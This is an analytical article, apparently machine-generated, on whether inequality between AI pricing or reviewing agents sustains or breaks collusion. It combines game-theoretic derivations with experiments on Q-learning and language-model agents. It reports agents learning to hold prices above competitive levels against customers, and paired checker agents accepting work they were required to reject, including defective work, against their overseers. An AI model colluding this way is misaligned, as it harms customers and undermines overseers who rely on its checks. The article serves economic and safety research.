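# How inequality between AI agents affects whether they collude against third parties

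## What keeps collusion going, and the ways agents can be unequal

Collusion is coordination between agents that benefits them at the expense of a third party. The classic case is a cartel, in which a few sellers together keep their prices high and their customers pay the difference. Economists have long studied what sustains cartels, and in particular whether they can survive when members differ in costs, patience or plant size. The usual view in merger policy is that similar firms collude more easily.

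An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps without a person choosing each one. Most current agents run on a large language model, a system that takes in text and produces text. Firms have started to give these agents decisions that managers used to make. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, last revised August 2026) lists Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the companies that have adopted generative AI for pricing. Developers also have agents review each other's code. These agents come from different vendors, cost different amounts to run, follow different instructions and see different data. Such inequality might protect third parties, or it might only determine which agent gets the larger share. Which of these happens depends on what keeps collusion going.

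### Collusion and ordinary cooperation

Most cooperation between AI agents is what their users want. For example, two agents can divide a programming job and pass each other notes without harming anyone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) therefore reserves the term "AI collusion" for unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Definitions differ on what else the term requires. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reviews several and lists three common elements: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a mutual benefit at someone else's expense. It also records a simpler definition, under which agents collude against a victim if they act to benefit jointly at the victim's expense.

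The simpler definition suits AI agents better because it is easier to establish who gains and who loses than to establish intention or secrecy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that it is hard to ascribe an intention to a simple trading algorithm. It is also hard to say what secrecy means between two systems that communicate only through the prices they post. The party that loses may be a customer, a user, or an overseer, meaning someone who assigns the agents' tasks, checks their work and sets their rewards.

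Two shops sell the same phone charger, and an AI agent sets the price at each. A charger costs either shop 10 euros, and ten customers come by each day, each willing to pay up to 20. If both agents charge 20 and the customers split evenly, each shop earns 50 euros a day and the customers pay twice what the chargers cost the shops. The collusion is explicit if the agents agree on this by communicating, and tacit if they arrive at it and keep to it without communicating. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission's competition department, stress that tacit collusion may not be collusion in the legal sense. Economists use the name because the outcome resembles a cartel's.

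Collusion can also occur outside markets, between agents that check each other's work. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of language-model agents through ten rounds. In each round, both agents completed a task and then accepted or rejected their partner's work. They were allowed to accept it only after receiving the partner's complete work log, but the logs were too long for the message channel, so the rule required them to reject every time. In pairs without special training, both agents still accepted in 65 percent of rounds. In about one verdict in ten, an agent accepted defective work, which harms anyone who relies on the check.

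### The condition each agent must meet

The temptation to undercut threatens the two shops' arrangement. While one shop charges 20, the other can charge 19.99, take all ten customers and earn almost 100 instead of 50. Economists call breaking a collusive arrangement for an immediate gain a deviation. If the shops met only once, each would undercut the other until the price reached 10. At this competitive price, no seller can earn more in a single period by changing its own price while the others keep theirs (the one-shot Nash equilibrium).

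Repeated interaction can deter a seller from deviating, because the others can retaliate later. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, retaliation works only if the deviator's losses from it outweigh the gain from deviating, and if the other sellers still find it in their interest to retaliate after a deviation. The simplest scheme is the grim trigger, in which any deviation leads to a permanent return to competition.

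The discount factor, δ, determines how much the future loss matters to an agent. It is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the agent values the next period's payoff relative to this one's. For a firm that can borrow and lend freely at interest rate R per period, δ equals 1/(1 + R), so 5 percent interest gives a δ of about 0.95. An agent has a lower δ if its owner may replace it before the next period.

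Now take any agent i and three profits per period. C is its profit while everyone colludes, D its profit in the period in which it deviates, and N its profit under punishment. Colluding forever brings C + δC + δ²C and so on, which sums to C/(1 − δ). Deviating brings D once and N in every period afterwards, which is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). The agent does at least as well by colluding if

C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ).

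Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, and collecting the terms in δ gives

**δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).**

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the lowest patience at which an agent prefers colluding to cheating. Its numerator, D − C, is the one-time gain from cheating. Its denominator, D − N, is that gain plus the loss in each later period, C − N. A bigger temptation raises the critical discount factor, and a harsher punishment lowers it. For the shops, D is 100, C is 50 and N is 0, so the critical discount factor is 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.6, colluding is worth 50/0.4 = 125, compared with 100 for cheating. With a discount factor of 0.4, colluding is worth only about 83, so collusion fails.

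With n identical shops, each gets 1/n of the customers while colluding but can take all of them by undercutting the others. The critical discount factor is therefore 1 − 1/n, which is 0.67 for three shops and 0.9 for ten. It rises with the number of shops because each shop has a smaller share to lose and more customers to gain.

Each agent has its own condition, with its own δ, C, D and N, and collusion lasts only if every agent's condition holds. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) states this for two sellers with different discount factors, where the target price survives only if both discount factors are high enough. Whether collusion lasts therefore depends on the agent furthest below its own critical discount factor, or with the least room above it. Suppose the customers split 60 to 40 between the two shops. The critical discount factor is then 0.4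 for the larger shop and 0.6 for the smaller, which has more customers to take from its rival and less to lose if collusion ends. Two shops with a discount factor of 0.55 could sustain an even split but not this one. Ivaldi and colleagues caution that unequal market shares usually have a deeper cause, such as unequal costs, and that studies should focus on that cause.

The value of N depends on the punishment. In the charger market, the grim trigger pushes the deviator's profit to zero, and no punishment can push it lower because a shop can always refuse to sell at a loss. In many other markets, firms still earn some profit when they compete, so rivals may be able to punish a deviator more harshly than by competing with it. N is then the payoff under the harshest credible punishment, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold a deviator to while still wanting to carry out the punishment.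 *Optimal Collusion under Cost Asymmetry* (Miklós-Thal, 2008) shows that changing only the assumed punishment can change the conclusions about unequal firms.

Some collusion needs no punishment to sustain it. Where D is smaller than C, the critical discount factor is negative, and even an agent with no regard for the future will collude. This was true of the mutual checkers that Luo and colleagues studied. Each agent earned 10 points if its own verdict matched the truth and 10 more if its partner's verdict did, and the agents' work was correct 87 percent of the time. Two agents that accept everything can therefore expect 17.4 points each per round. An agent that goes back to rejecting while its partner still accepts can expect 10. If both reject, as the rule required, each can expect 2.6. An agent that cheats on the arrangement loses points immediately, so making one agent less patient would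 not break it up. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* counts such cases, where the agents' interests already coincide and only the outsider objects, as collusion, although the usual economic definitions leave them out.

### Setting prices and setting quantities

The charger shops compete in prices, which economists call Bertrand competition. In Cournot competition, each producer decides how much to make and the total determines the price, roughly as in markets for oil or electricity. AI agents could compete in either way, in prices when they bid for tasks or in quantities when they decide how much output to put on a market.

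The difference affects the size of both the temptation to deviate and the punishment for it. Suppose two producers each pay 40 per unit and sell in a market where the price is 100 minus half the total quantity. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) gave language-model agents this form of demand in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*. If the producers collude fully, they make 30 units each, sell at 70 and earn 900 apiece. If they compete, they make 40 each, sell at 60 and earn 800. If one expands to 45 while the other stays at 30, the price is 62.5 and the deviator earns 1,012.5.

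Real products are rarely perfect substitutes, and most experiments with pricing algorithms use a demand model called logit, in which a cheaper seller gains many customers but not all of them. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a version with four sellers, each of which earns 0.201 when they collude and 0.082 when they compete. The best single-period price cut, from 2.05 to about 1.60, raises the profit of the seller that makes it to roughly 0.355. The table applies the condition, with a grim trigger, to each market.

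| Market | C | D | N | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers, identical products, prices | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Three sellers, identical products, prices | 33.3 | 100 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Two producers, quantities | 900 | 1,012.5 | 800 | 0.53 |
| Four sellers, differing products, prices | 0.201 | 0.355 | 0.082 | 0.56 |

The figures for the two-seller price market and the quantity market are close, but for different reasons. A shop that cuts its price doubles its profit and then loses all of it, while a Cournot producer that deviates raises its profit by an eighth and then earns a ninth less than it did under collusion. An inequality that changes how much a deviator can gain, or how severely its rivals can punish it, can therefore affect the two markets quite differently.

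### Learning to collude without instructions

The condition identifies when collusion is possible for agents that calculate their payoffs. Until fairly recently, it was an open question whether a learning algorithm would learn to collude on its own. Two sets of experiments, both with similar agents, did the most to settle it.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested two identical agents that used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that learns the long-run value of each action in each situation. The agents chose among 15 prices in a logit market, remembered only the previous period's prices, and had a discount factor of 0.95. Nobody instructed them to collude, and they could not communicate. After practicing for typically hundreds of thousands of periods, they reached 70 to 90 percent on a collusion index that measures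 profit, where 0 percent is competition and 100 percent is joint monopoly. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price, the other cut too, and both then raised their prices again over several periods. Agents without memory, which cannot punish price cuts, stayed close to competitive profits.

That last check matters because a high price alone does not prove collusion. Calvano and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak in which algorithms that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits restricted output even more than far-sighted ones did. Such algorithms cannot sustain collusion, so they had more likely failed to learn the most profitable strategy.

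Fish and colleagues then replaced Q-learning with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, in the same kind of two-seller market. They told each agent to maximize long-run profit, but did not give it the demand function or tell it that its competitor was a computer. Prices settled within a few hundred periods, whereas Q-learning had needed hundreds of thousands. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts, and prices settled above the competitive level with both. The prompt that stressed long-run profit brought total profits close to the monopoly level, while the one that mentioned that lower prices sell more units led to lower prices.

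The experimenters also tested whether an agent's written plan affects its prices. They rewound a simulation and replaced the plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the agent then set substantially higher prices. In February 2026 they repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit-focused prompt. The average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of about 1.47 and the monopoly price of about 1.93.

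Both studies included some robustness checks with unequal sellers, such as Calvano and colleagues' tests of unequal costs, but the main results come from agents facing copies of themselves. Even then, results vary a good deal with the kind of agent. Lee filled four-seller markets with four copies of the same inexpensive model. Copies of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79 percent of the available collusive profit, copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72 percent, and copies of a DeepSeek model 24 percent. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 nano captured none because their prices rose to an average of 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and drove customers away.

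### From firms to AI agents

Asymmetry is inequality between agents in something that affects their incentives. Economists have studied four kinds most, and each has a fairly direct counterpart among AI agents.

| Asymmetry | Between firms | Between AI agents | Where it enters the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cost of producing a unit | Cost per task | C, D and N |
| Patience | Interest rate, managers' horizons | Time horizon in the agent's instructions | δ |
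| Capacity | Size of plant | Compute budget or rate limit (a cap on requests per minute) | D, and N for the rivals it has to punish |
| Information | Sight of rivals' prices and sales | Access to logs of what other agents did | The chance that a deviation leads to N |

Costs per task already differ widely. Vendors charge by the token, a short chunk of text. When Lee ran the experiment, list prices for a million input tokens ranged from 5 cents for GPT-5 nano to a dollar for Claude Haiku 4.5, even though each model was from its provider's cheapest tier. Lee left these prices out of the simulated sellers' profits and gave every seller the same unit cost, but a company that sells work done by such models would have to pay them.

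Patience is the least secure of the four translations. Keppo and colleagues wrote a discount factor into each agent's prompt and found that it moved prices in the expected direction. Fish and colleagues told agents in plain words that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later, and prices barely changed, averaging 1.685 with the remark and 1.689 without it. The agents' written plans mentioned price wars more often than before, so the remark may have drawn their attention to the future when it was meant to make them discount it. Lin and colleagues warn that little is known about how language models weigh later payoffs. An experimenter can set an instruction about the horizon, but the discount factor in the condition describes how an agent actually behaves, and the two need not match.

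A difference in capability between two agents can make collusion more or less likely, because capability affects several parameters in the condition at once. Replacing one agent with a larger model probably raises that agent's cost per task. The larger model may also keep track of a longer history, and so detect deviations its predecessor missed, or follow a long-run plan more consistently. It may run more slowly or hit its rate limit sooner. Some of these changes make deviation less attractive for one agent, while others make it more attractive for the other.

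A single setting in a simple algorithm can have two effects. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor of their Q-learning agents, the collusion index fell as theory predicts, from over 80 percent to 16 percent at a discount factor of 0.35. Below that, it crept up again. Their explanation is that the discount factor also governs how fast new experience overwrites old, so lowering it made the agents less patient and also changed how they learned.

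Agents can also differ in kind, without either being plainly stronger, because they come from different vendors or learn by different methods. Lee's four models, for example, all came from the bottom of their providers' ranges and ran with reasoning off or at the minimum, yet they behaved very differently from one another.

### Four questions inside one word

A claim that collusion "holds" among unequal agents can mean at least four things: that a collusive arrangement is possible, that the agents find one, that it lasts, or that it does much harm to the third party.

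The critical discount factor is the minimum at which collusion is possible, and software can often meet it easily. At 5 percent annual interest and with prices that change daily, the discount factor per period is 0.99987. By the 1 − 1/n rule, that is high enough for several thousand identical sellers to sustain the monopoly price, though nobody expects that many to manage it. The theory identifies which arrangements could sustain themselves, but Ivaldi and colleagues and Miklós-Thal both say explicitly that it does not determine which one, if any, the firms will reach.

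Agents find an arrangement through search and luck. In 4 of the 20 markets that Lee filled with Gemini agents, every agent stayed at 3.00, the price they had all happened to start with. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, though each seller earned less than half of its competitive profit. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners started out identical, but only a little over a quarter of the sessions ended with both agents charging the same constant price. The rest ended in unequal prices, cycles, or both.

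Many experiments do not measure how long an arrangement lasts. Keppo and colleagues ended a run once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 consecutive periods. This shows that the agents converged, but not whether the price would have held after a disturbance or for another thousand rounds.

The harm to customers does not always track how stable an arrangement is or how much the agents gain from it. A cartel that keeps its price one percent above the competitive level may last forever and do little harm. The GPT-5 nano sellers had no stable arrangement and earned less than competing sellers would have, yet their customers paid more than a monopolist would have charged. The definition of collusion used here excludes that case, despite the harm, because the agents did not benefit. Keppo and colleagues prove that the critical discount factor rises with the price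 the sellers are trying to sustain, so an inequality that rules out the monopoly price can still leave a lower collusive price sustainable. Evidence that an asymmetry "breaks" collusion may therefore show only that it reduces the overcharge.

### The gap and the average

Comparing equal and unequal agents can also mislead. Experimenters usually create inequality by handicapping one of two similar agents. This opens a gap between the agents but also lowers their average, so either change could explain the result.

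In the example of the two charger shops, the critical discount factor is 0.5 with an even split, so two agents with discount factors of 0.7 collude. If one agent's discount factor drops to 0.4, collusion fails because of the inequality, since two agents at the average of 0.55 would have colluded. If it drops to 0.2 instead, collusion also fails, but the inequality makes no difference, because two agents at the average of 0.45 would not have colluded either.

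In an experiment by Keppo and colleagues, two patient language-model agents, each with a prompted discount factor of 0.95, raised prices 22 percent above the competitive level. When one agent had a discount factor of 0 instead, the increase was 10 percent, and when both did, it vanished. Keppo and colleagues read the smaller increase in the mixed pair as evidence that differences in patience weaken collusion. But the mixed pair also had a lower average discount factor, 0.475 rather than 0.95. Its 10 percent increase was close to 11 percent, the midpoint between the results for the two equal pairs, which is what one would expect if each agent's patience contributed its share and the difference between them had no effect. Testing a pair with discount factors of 0.475 each would separate the two explanations, but the main patience experiments covered only pairs with two patient agents, two impatient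 agents, or one of each.

Holding the agents' average patience fixed can also change what the theory predicts. If two agents must split the customers evenly, making one more patient and the other less can only make collusion harder, because the less patient agent must still be patient enough on its own to keep colluding. If they can adjust their shares, the less patient agent can take more of the customers, which gives it more to lose if collusion ends. *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, which keeps firms symmetric in everything except discounting, accordingly states its requirement for collusion in terms of their average discount factor.

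Other asymmetries need the same care in choosing a comparison. Two sellers with unit costs of 10 and 14 should be compared with two sellers at 12, because a pair at 10 has lower costs overall as well as equal ones. When agents differ in kind, no such halfway agent exists, so Lee compared each mixed market with the average outcome of the unmixed markets of its members. Two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents together reached a collusion index of 0.73. Mixing appears to have had almost no effect if this market is compared with the all-Gemini market, at 0.72, but to have tripled collusion if it is compared with the all-DeepSeek market, at 0.24. The mixed market's index was 0.25 higher than the average of the two, 0.48.

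## Unequal costs

A cost advantage changes all three profits in the condition for collusion, and most economists expect it to hinder cartels overall. Ivaldi and colleagues take this view, while Miklós-Thal accepts only part of it.

Suppose two AI agents sell the same translation service. At a price of p euros, customers buy 10 − p translations an hour, all from whichever agent charges less. One agent runs on a computer that its owner has already paid for, so an extra translation costs it nothing. The other rents a model and pays 1 euro per translation.

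### The conventional case

The two agents would each earn the most at a different price. On its own, the low-cost agent would earn p(10 − p), which peaks at 25 euros an hour when the price is 5. The high-cost agent would earn (p − 1)(10 − p), which peaks at a price of 5.5. Ivaldi and colleagues add that sellers with different costs may have no obvious price to settle on, which makes tacit collusion harder to start. Joint profit would be highest if the low-cost agent did all the work, but the high-cost agent would then earn nothing from agreeing not to compete.

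The low-cost agent also does well without collusion. If the two compete, it charges just under 1 euro, sells about 9 translations and earns about 9 euros an hour, while its rival earns nothing. It therefore has less reason to join a cartel and less to lose if one ends. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, an inefficient firm cannot hurt an efficient one much more than competition does without hurting itself even more.

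The third argument is that the low-cost agent gains more by deviating. If both agents charge 5 and split the customers evenly, the low-cost agent earns 12.5 and can get 25 by undercutting slightly, while the high-cost agent earns 10 and can get 20. The low-cost agent gains more euros, but both agents double their profit, so their critical discount factors would be equal if punishment left both with nothing. The argument is stronger if the agents compromise on a price above 5, because the low-cost agent can then deviate to the price it prefers as well as take its rival's customers.

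At a price of 5, the agents need different discount factors to sustain collusion only because their punishment payoffs differ. Under the grim trigger, the high-cost agent needs a discount factor of at least (20 − 10)/(20 − 0) = 0.5, and the low-cost agent needs at least (25 − 12.5)/(25 − 9) = 0.78.

A larger share of the customers makes the low-cost agent more willing to collude. If its share is s, it needs a discount factor of at least 25(1 − s)/16, while its rival needs at least s. The two requirements are equal when s is 25/41, or 61 percent, so the pair can collude at a discount factor of 0.61. Bae's 1987 model chose firms' shares with a rule of this kind, which equalizes these requirements and is called balanced temptation, while Harrington assumed in 1991 that firms bargain over their shares. Miklós-Thal points out that both relied on the grim trigger, as did Rothschild in 1999 for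 firms that compete in quantities.

If the rival's cost is 2 instead of 1, the low-cost agent earns 16 under competition but only 12.5 from an equal split. Equal sharing therefore cannot last, however patient the agents are. For collusion to hold, the low-cost agent would need about 74 percent of the customers, and both agents would need a discount factor of at least 0.74.

These results depend only on g, the fraction of its monopoly profit that the low-cost seller keeps under competition. It is 0.36 when the rival's cost is 1 and 0.64 when it is 2. The critical discount factor is 1/(2 − 2g) with equal shares and 1/(2 − g) with the best shares. Ivaldi and colleagues derive equivalent formulas for a market in which a fixed number of customers will pay up to a set limit.

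They also show that, in such a market, a better product has the same effect as a lower cost. If every customer would pay 1 euro more for one agent's translations than for the other's, the better agent is in the same position as one whose costs are 1 euro lower. The conventional case therefore also covers differences in capability that affect the quality of what the agents sell.

The prospect of a cost advantage can also hinder collusion. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two equal firms. In each period, there is a probability ρ that one of them makes an innovation that drives the other out. The critical discount factor rises from 1/2 to 1/(2(1 − ρ)) because neither firm can count on collusion lasting. It is 0.56 if the probability is 10 percent per period, but only 0.505 if prices change daily and such an innovation comes once in a hundred days on average.

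Merger authorities have reasoned similarly. The US merger guidelines, as Miklós-Thal quoted them in 2008, linked how similar firms are to how well they can agree on terms and detect or punish deviations. Davies, Olczak and Coles (2011), in *Tacit collusion, firm asymmetries and numbers*, examined the European Commission's merger cases. The Commission rarely saw a danger of tacit collusion, and when it did, the market usually had two firms of roughly equal size. Those cases predate new guidelines that will apply to mergers notified from 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026).

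By contrast, Davies and Olczak report that the cartels authorities have prosecuted had six members on average, often of very unequal size. This may be because members of such cartels usually talk to each other, which makes it easier to agree on prices and shares. Unequal size also does not necessarily mean unequal costs. On costs, Ivaldi and colleagues cite laboratory games by Mason, Phillips and Nowell, in which pairs of human players cooperated more often when their costs were equal.

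### Holding the low-cost seller to zero

In the calculations so far, the low-cost agent earns 9 euros an hour under punishment. Miklós-Thal argues that the high-cost agent can punish it more harshly. When agents with costs of 0 and 1 compete for a single period, every price from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium in which both agents post that price and all the customers buy from the low-cost agent. If the low-cost agent raises its price, it loses every customer to its rival, and the rival can win customers only by selling below cost.

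Under the standard grim trigger, the agents return to the equilibrium at a price of 1, whichever of them deviated. They could instead move to a price of 1 if the high-cost agent deviated and 0 if the low-cost agent did. At a price of 0, the low-cost agent serves everyone at cost and earns nothing from then on. Neither agent can gain by departing from either punishment, since each repeats an equilibrium of the single-period game. Because the low-cost agent would earn nothing during its punishment, it needs a discount factor of only (25 − 12.5)/25 = 0.5 to keep colluding, the same as two equal sellers.

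The table extends the example to other costs for the high-cost agent, keeping the price at 5. The last column adds the requirement that the low-cost agent earn at least as much as it would under competition.

| High-cost agent's cost | Low-cost agent's profit under competition | Grim trigger, equal shares | Grim trigger, best shares | Harshest punishment | Harshest punishment, low-cost agent no worse off than under competition |
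|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 16 | impossible | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 21 | impossible | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

With a rival cost of 2, the threat of earning nothing can keep the low-cost agent in an equal split that earns it 12.5, even though it would earn 16 under competition. Miklós-Thal acknowledges that firms may get locked into such arrangements. But it is hard to see why the low-cost agent would enter one voluntarily, and the arrangement does not meet the definition of collusion, which requires that both agents benefit. To gain from colluding, the low-cost agent needs at least 64 percent of the customers, and its rival will accept the rest only if the discount factor is at least 0.64. With a rival cost of 3, the harsher punishment lowers the required discount factor only from 0.86 to 0.84. Harsh punishment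 therefore removes most of the obstacle to collusion when the cost gap is moderate, but little of it when the gap is large.

The punishment itself is also questionable, because to hold the low-cost agent to zero profit, the high-cost agent must post a price of 0 although each translation costs it 1 euro. It loses nothing as long as every customer goes to the other agent. But if the low-cost agent raised its price by mistake, the high-cost agent would have to deliver 10 translations at a loss of 1 euro each. A price of 1 would never earn it less and would sometimes earn it more, so a price of 0 is what game theory calls a weakly dominated strategy. Economists commonly dismiss equilibria that rely on such strategies as implausible. The risk seems especially relevant to learning algorithms, which try out prices at random while they learn.

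Miklós-Thal has two answers. One is that with three or more sellers, only one has to match the low-cost seller's price in any period, so the others can take turns matching it and none of them plays a dominated strategy all the time.

With two sellers, the punishment can be short and severe, followed by a return to collusion. Economists call this a stick-and-carrot punishment. The deviator must sell below its cost for a few periods, so its cost has to be above zero. Adding 1 euro to every cost and price in the example makes this possible without changing any profits. If the discount factor is 0.6, the low-cost agent could charge about 0.34 for two periods, losing about 7 euros an hour in each, then return to earning 12.5. The losses exactly cancel the later gains, so the punishment is worth zero to it. If it refuses to sell at a loss, it earns nothing in that period and the punishment starts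 again. The high-cost agent still posts prices below its cost, but only during those two periods, and it gains from the return to collusion afterwards.

At exactly zero, the low-cost agent is indifferent between accepting the punishment and refusing it, and if it refuses, its rival has to serve the customers at a loss. A slightly milder punishment would give it a definite reason to comply, but would slightly raise the critical discount factor. The answer for two sellers also holds only if they are patient enough to sustain some collusion. For quantity competition, Vasconcelos found stick-and-carrot punishments in 2005, though Miklós-Thal notes that they are as harsh as possible only for a limited range of parameters.

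The threshold of 1/2 applies to some collusive arrangements, but not to those that serve the sellers best. An arrangement is efficient for the sellers if no other price and division of customers would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. Splitting customers evenly at a price of 5 is not efficient. A slightly higher price would barely reduce the low-cost agent's profit, because 5 is the price that maximizes it, but would clearly benefit the high-cost agent, which could give up a few customers in return. Efficient prices are therefore above 5 unless the low-cost agent makes all the sales. When the price is above 5, the low-cost agent gains extra by deviating, because it can lower its price to 5. Miklós-Thal proves that this always raises the critical discount factor above 1/2.

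In the translation market, however, the critical discount factor for efficient collusion rises only from 0.501 when the rival's cost is 1, at a price of about 5.28, to 0.51 when the rival's cost is 3. Getting the low-cost agent to join is a much bigger obstacle here than agreeing on an efficient price. All of this assumes that the sellers cannot make side payments, which would change how they divide the gains. *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (Martin, Normann and colleagues, 2025) examines that division.

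It also assumes that each seller's cost per unit stays the same however much it sells. In *Size distribution and anti-trust*, Lambertini and Sasaki (2000) let unit cost rise with output, more steeply for the smaller of two firms. They hold the industry's total capacity fixed and vary only how the firms divide it, so a wider gap does not change the average. In their example, the critical discount factor is 3/8 when the firms are equal and 4/9 when one is twice the size of the other. Punishment leaves both firms with zero profit, so the increase comes entirely from the temptation to deviate, which is stronger for the smaller, higher-cost firm. As the inequality becomes extreme, the critical discount factor falls towards zero, because a tiny firm that undercut its rival would find it too expensive to serve the whole market. This happens only if the deviator must serve every customer who comes.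 If it could turn some away, its critical discount factor would stay at 4/9.

### Algorithms with unequal costs

In tests with two Q-learning agents, Calvano and colleagues kept one agent's unit cost at 1 and lowered the other's. The collusion index fell from 85 percent with equal costs to 81 percent when the second agent's cost was 0.75, 76 percent when it was 0.5 and 71 percent when it was 0.25. In the last case, the low-cost agent would have made 72 percent of the two agents' sales under competition. This modest decline overstates how much harder coordination became, because the high-cost agent received a disproportionate share of the gains, and dividing them that way lowers total profit even if the agents coordinate just as well.

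The experiment cannot distinguish between the grim trigger and Miklós-Thal's harsher punishment, because the agents' discount factor of 0.95 would be enough for collusion in every row of the table above if the agents chose their shares well. Their punishments were also mild, at least when their costs were equal. Even after a forced price cut, prices stayed well above the competitive level.

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, reached a different conclusion with a much smaller cost gap (costs of 1 and 0.8). In the earlier experiment, both agents had the same learning settings and trained together until their strategies stopped changing. Competing firms would normally choose their own software, which would face rivals it had not trained with, so Luo and colleagues studied which agents such firms would choose.

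The researchers trained 500 pairs of Q-learning agents for each combination of costs. They picked three groups from these agents: those that had colluded little with their training partner, those that had colluded but were easy to exploit, and those that had colluded and did well against an opponent trying to exploit them. They combined each group with three speeds of further learning and added an untrained agent, which gave every firm ten options. Agents from different training pairs then played each other for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. The researchers used the average profits to find the equilibria, in which neither firm could gain by switching to another option.

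When both costs were 1, firms chose agents that colluded. The index reached about 70 percent in an equilibrium where each firm settled on a single option, and about 50 percent in one where they randomized among several. With costs of 1 and 0.8, the low-cost firm always chose an agent that had colluded little in training, and about nine times in ten this was the slowest learner of that group. The high-cost firm mostly chose an agent that had colluded but was hard to exploit. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang conclude that collusion no longer persists, because the low-cost firm has more to gain from undercutting.

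The low-cost firm's choice fits the conventional case. It already earns 0.31 per round under competition, about 70 percent of the 0.44 it would earn under joint monopoly, while the high-cost firm earns 0.17 against 0.30, or 57 percent. Calvano and colleagues' low-cost agent was in a similar position, but nobody could replace it with a more competitive one. Whether the agents trained together also matters. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang found that, even with equal costs, agents from the same training pair could exceed 80 percent on the index with little or no further learning. Most pairs that had not trained together and did not adapt earned less than they would have under competition.

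The firms still colluded to some extent despite the cost gap. In equilibrium, the high-cost firm earned about 0.19 and the low-cost firm about 0.36, both more than under competition. These profits correspond to a collusion index of a little under 30 percent, averaged over all 10,000 rounds.

It is also unclear how much of the decline comes from the inequality. Collusion was also weaker when the researchers gave both firms a cost of 0.8, which they attribute to a stronger incentive to undercut when costs are low. Over the full 10,000 rounds, the profits in the randomized equilibria imply an index of a little under 40 percent when both costs are 1 and about 20 percent when both are 0.8. The unequal pair falls roughly midway between them, as it would if the cost difference itself had no effect. In the equilibria where both firms settle on a single option, the figures are about 50 and 30 percent,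 and the unequal pair's index is no higher than the lower of the two. The published profits are rounded to two decimals, so each of these percentages could be off by several points.

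## Unequal patience

Unequal patience changes the discount factor, δ, but not the three profits in the condition, so its effect is easier to isolate than the effect of unequal costs.

### More customers for the less patient agent

In the charger market, an agent with a share s of the customers earns 100s euros a day by colluding, almost 100 by undercutting and nothing under punishment. Its critical discount factor is therefore 1 − s, so agent i keeps colluding if

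**sᵢ ≥ 1 − δᵢ.**

The less patient an agent is, the more customers it needs. With n agents, the shares add up to 1, so the minimum shares cannot add up to more than that: n − (δ₁ + … + δₙ) ≤ 1. Rearranging and dividing by n gives

**average δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.**

The threshold is the same as for identical shops, but it applies to the agents' average patience. If the average meets it, there are enough customers to give each agent its minimum share.

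Suppose one agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.3. Their average is 0.6, above the 0.5 that two agents need to sustain collusion. The table shows how much colluding forever is worth to each agent. Undercutting is worth 100 to either of them.

| Impatient agent's share | Value to the impatient agent | Value to the patient agent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71 | 500 | Impatient agent undercuts |
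| 70% | 100 | 300 | Collusion just holds |
| 80% | 114 | 200 | Collusion holds |
| 90% | 129 | 100 | Collusion just holds |
| 95% | 136 | 50 | Patient agent undercuts |

Collusion fails if the agents split the customers equally, but it works if the impatient agent gets 70 to 90 percent of them, and the customers still pay 20 euros. Two agents with discount factors of 0.6 would each need at least 40 percent, so each could get between 40 and 60 percent. The range of workable splits is 20 percentage points wide for both pairs, but inequality moves it away from the middle.

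Harrington (1989), in *Collusion among asymmetric firms*, established the average-patience rule for arrangements in which prices and shares stay constant. Obara and Zincenko prove in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms* that below the rule's threshold every equilibrium is competitive in every period, even if agents vary their shares over time.

An example with discount factors of 0.6 and 0.3 shows why. These agents need 40 and 70 percent of the customers, which adds up to 110 percent. The more patient agent could accept 30 percent today, 10 points less than it needs, but it would then need about 17 points more tomorrow, because it values tomorrow's customers at 0.6 times today's. Tomorrow the two agents would therefore need 127 percent. The share owed to the more patient agent keeps growing until it exceeds the whole market.

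In larger groups, Obara and Zincenko find that the most patient and the least patient firm tend to dominate the market in the long run. For example, agents with discount factors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 need at least 10, 20 and 50 percent of the market to keep colluding. If the spare 20 percent goes to the most patient agent, which is the most willing to wait for it, the middle agent ends up with the smallest share, 20 percent.

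### Trading early profits for later ones

Rescheduling who gets which customers can benefit both agents if their discount factors differ, but not if they are the same, because then both agents value each day's profit alike. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, proved that players with different discount factors can often reach payoffs that no mixture of single-period outcomes would give them.

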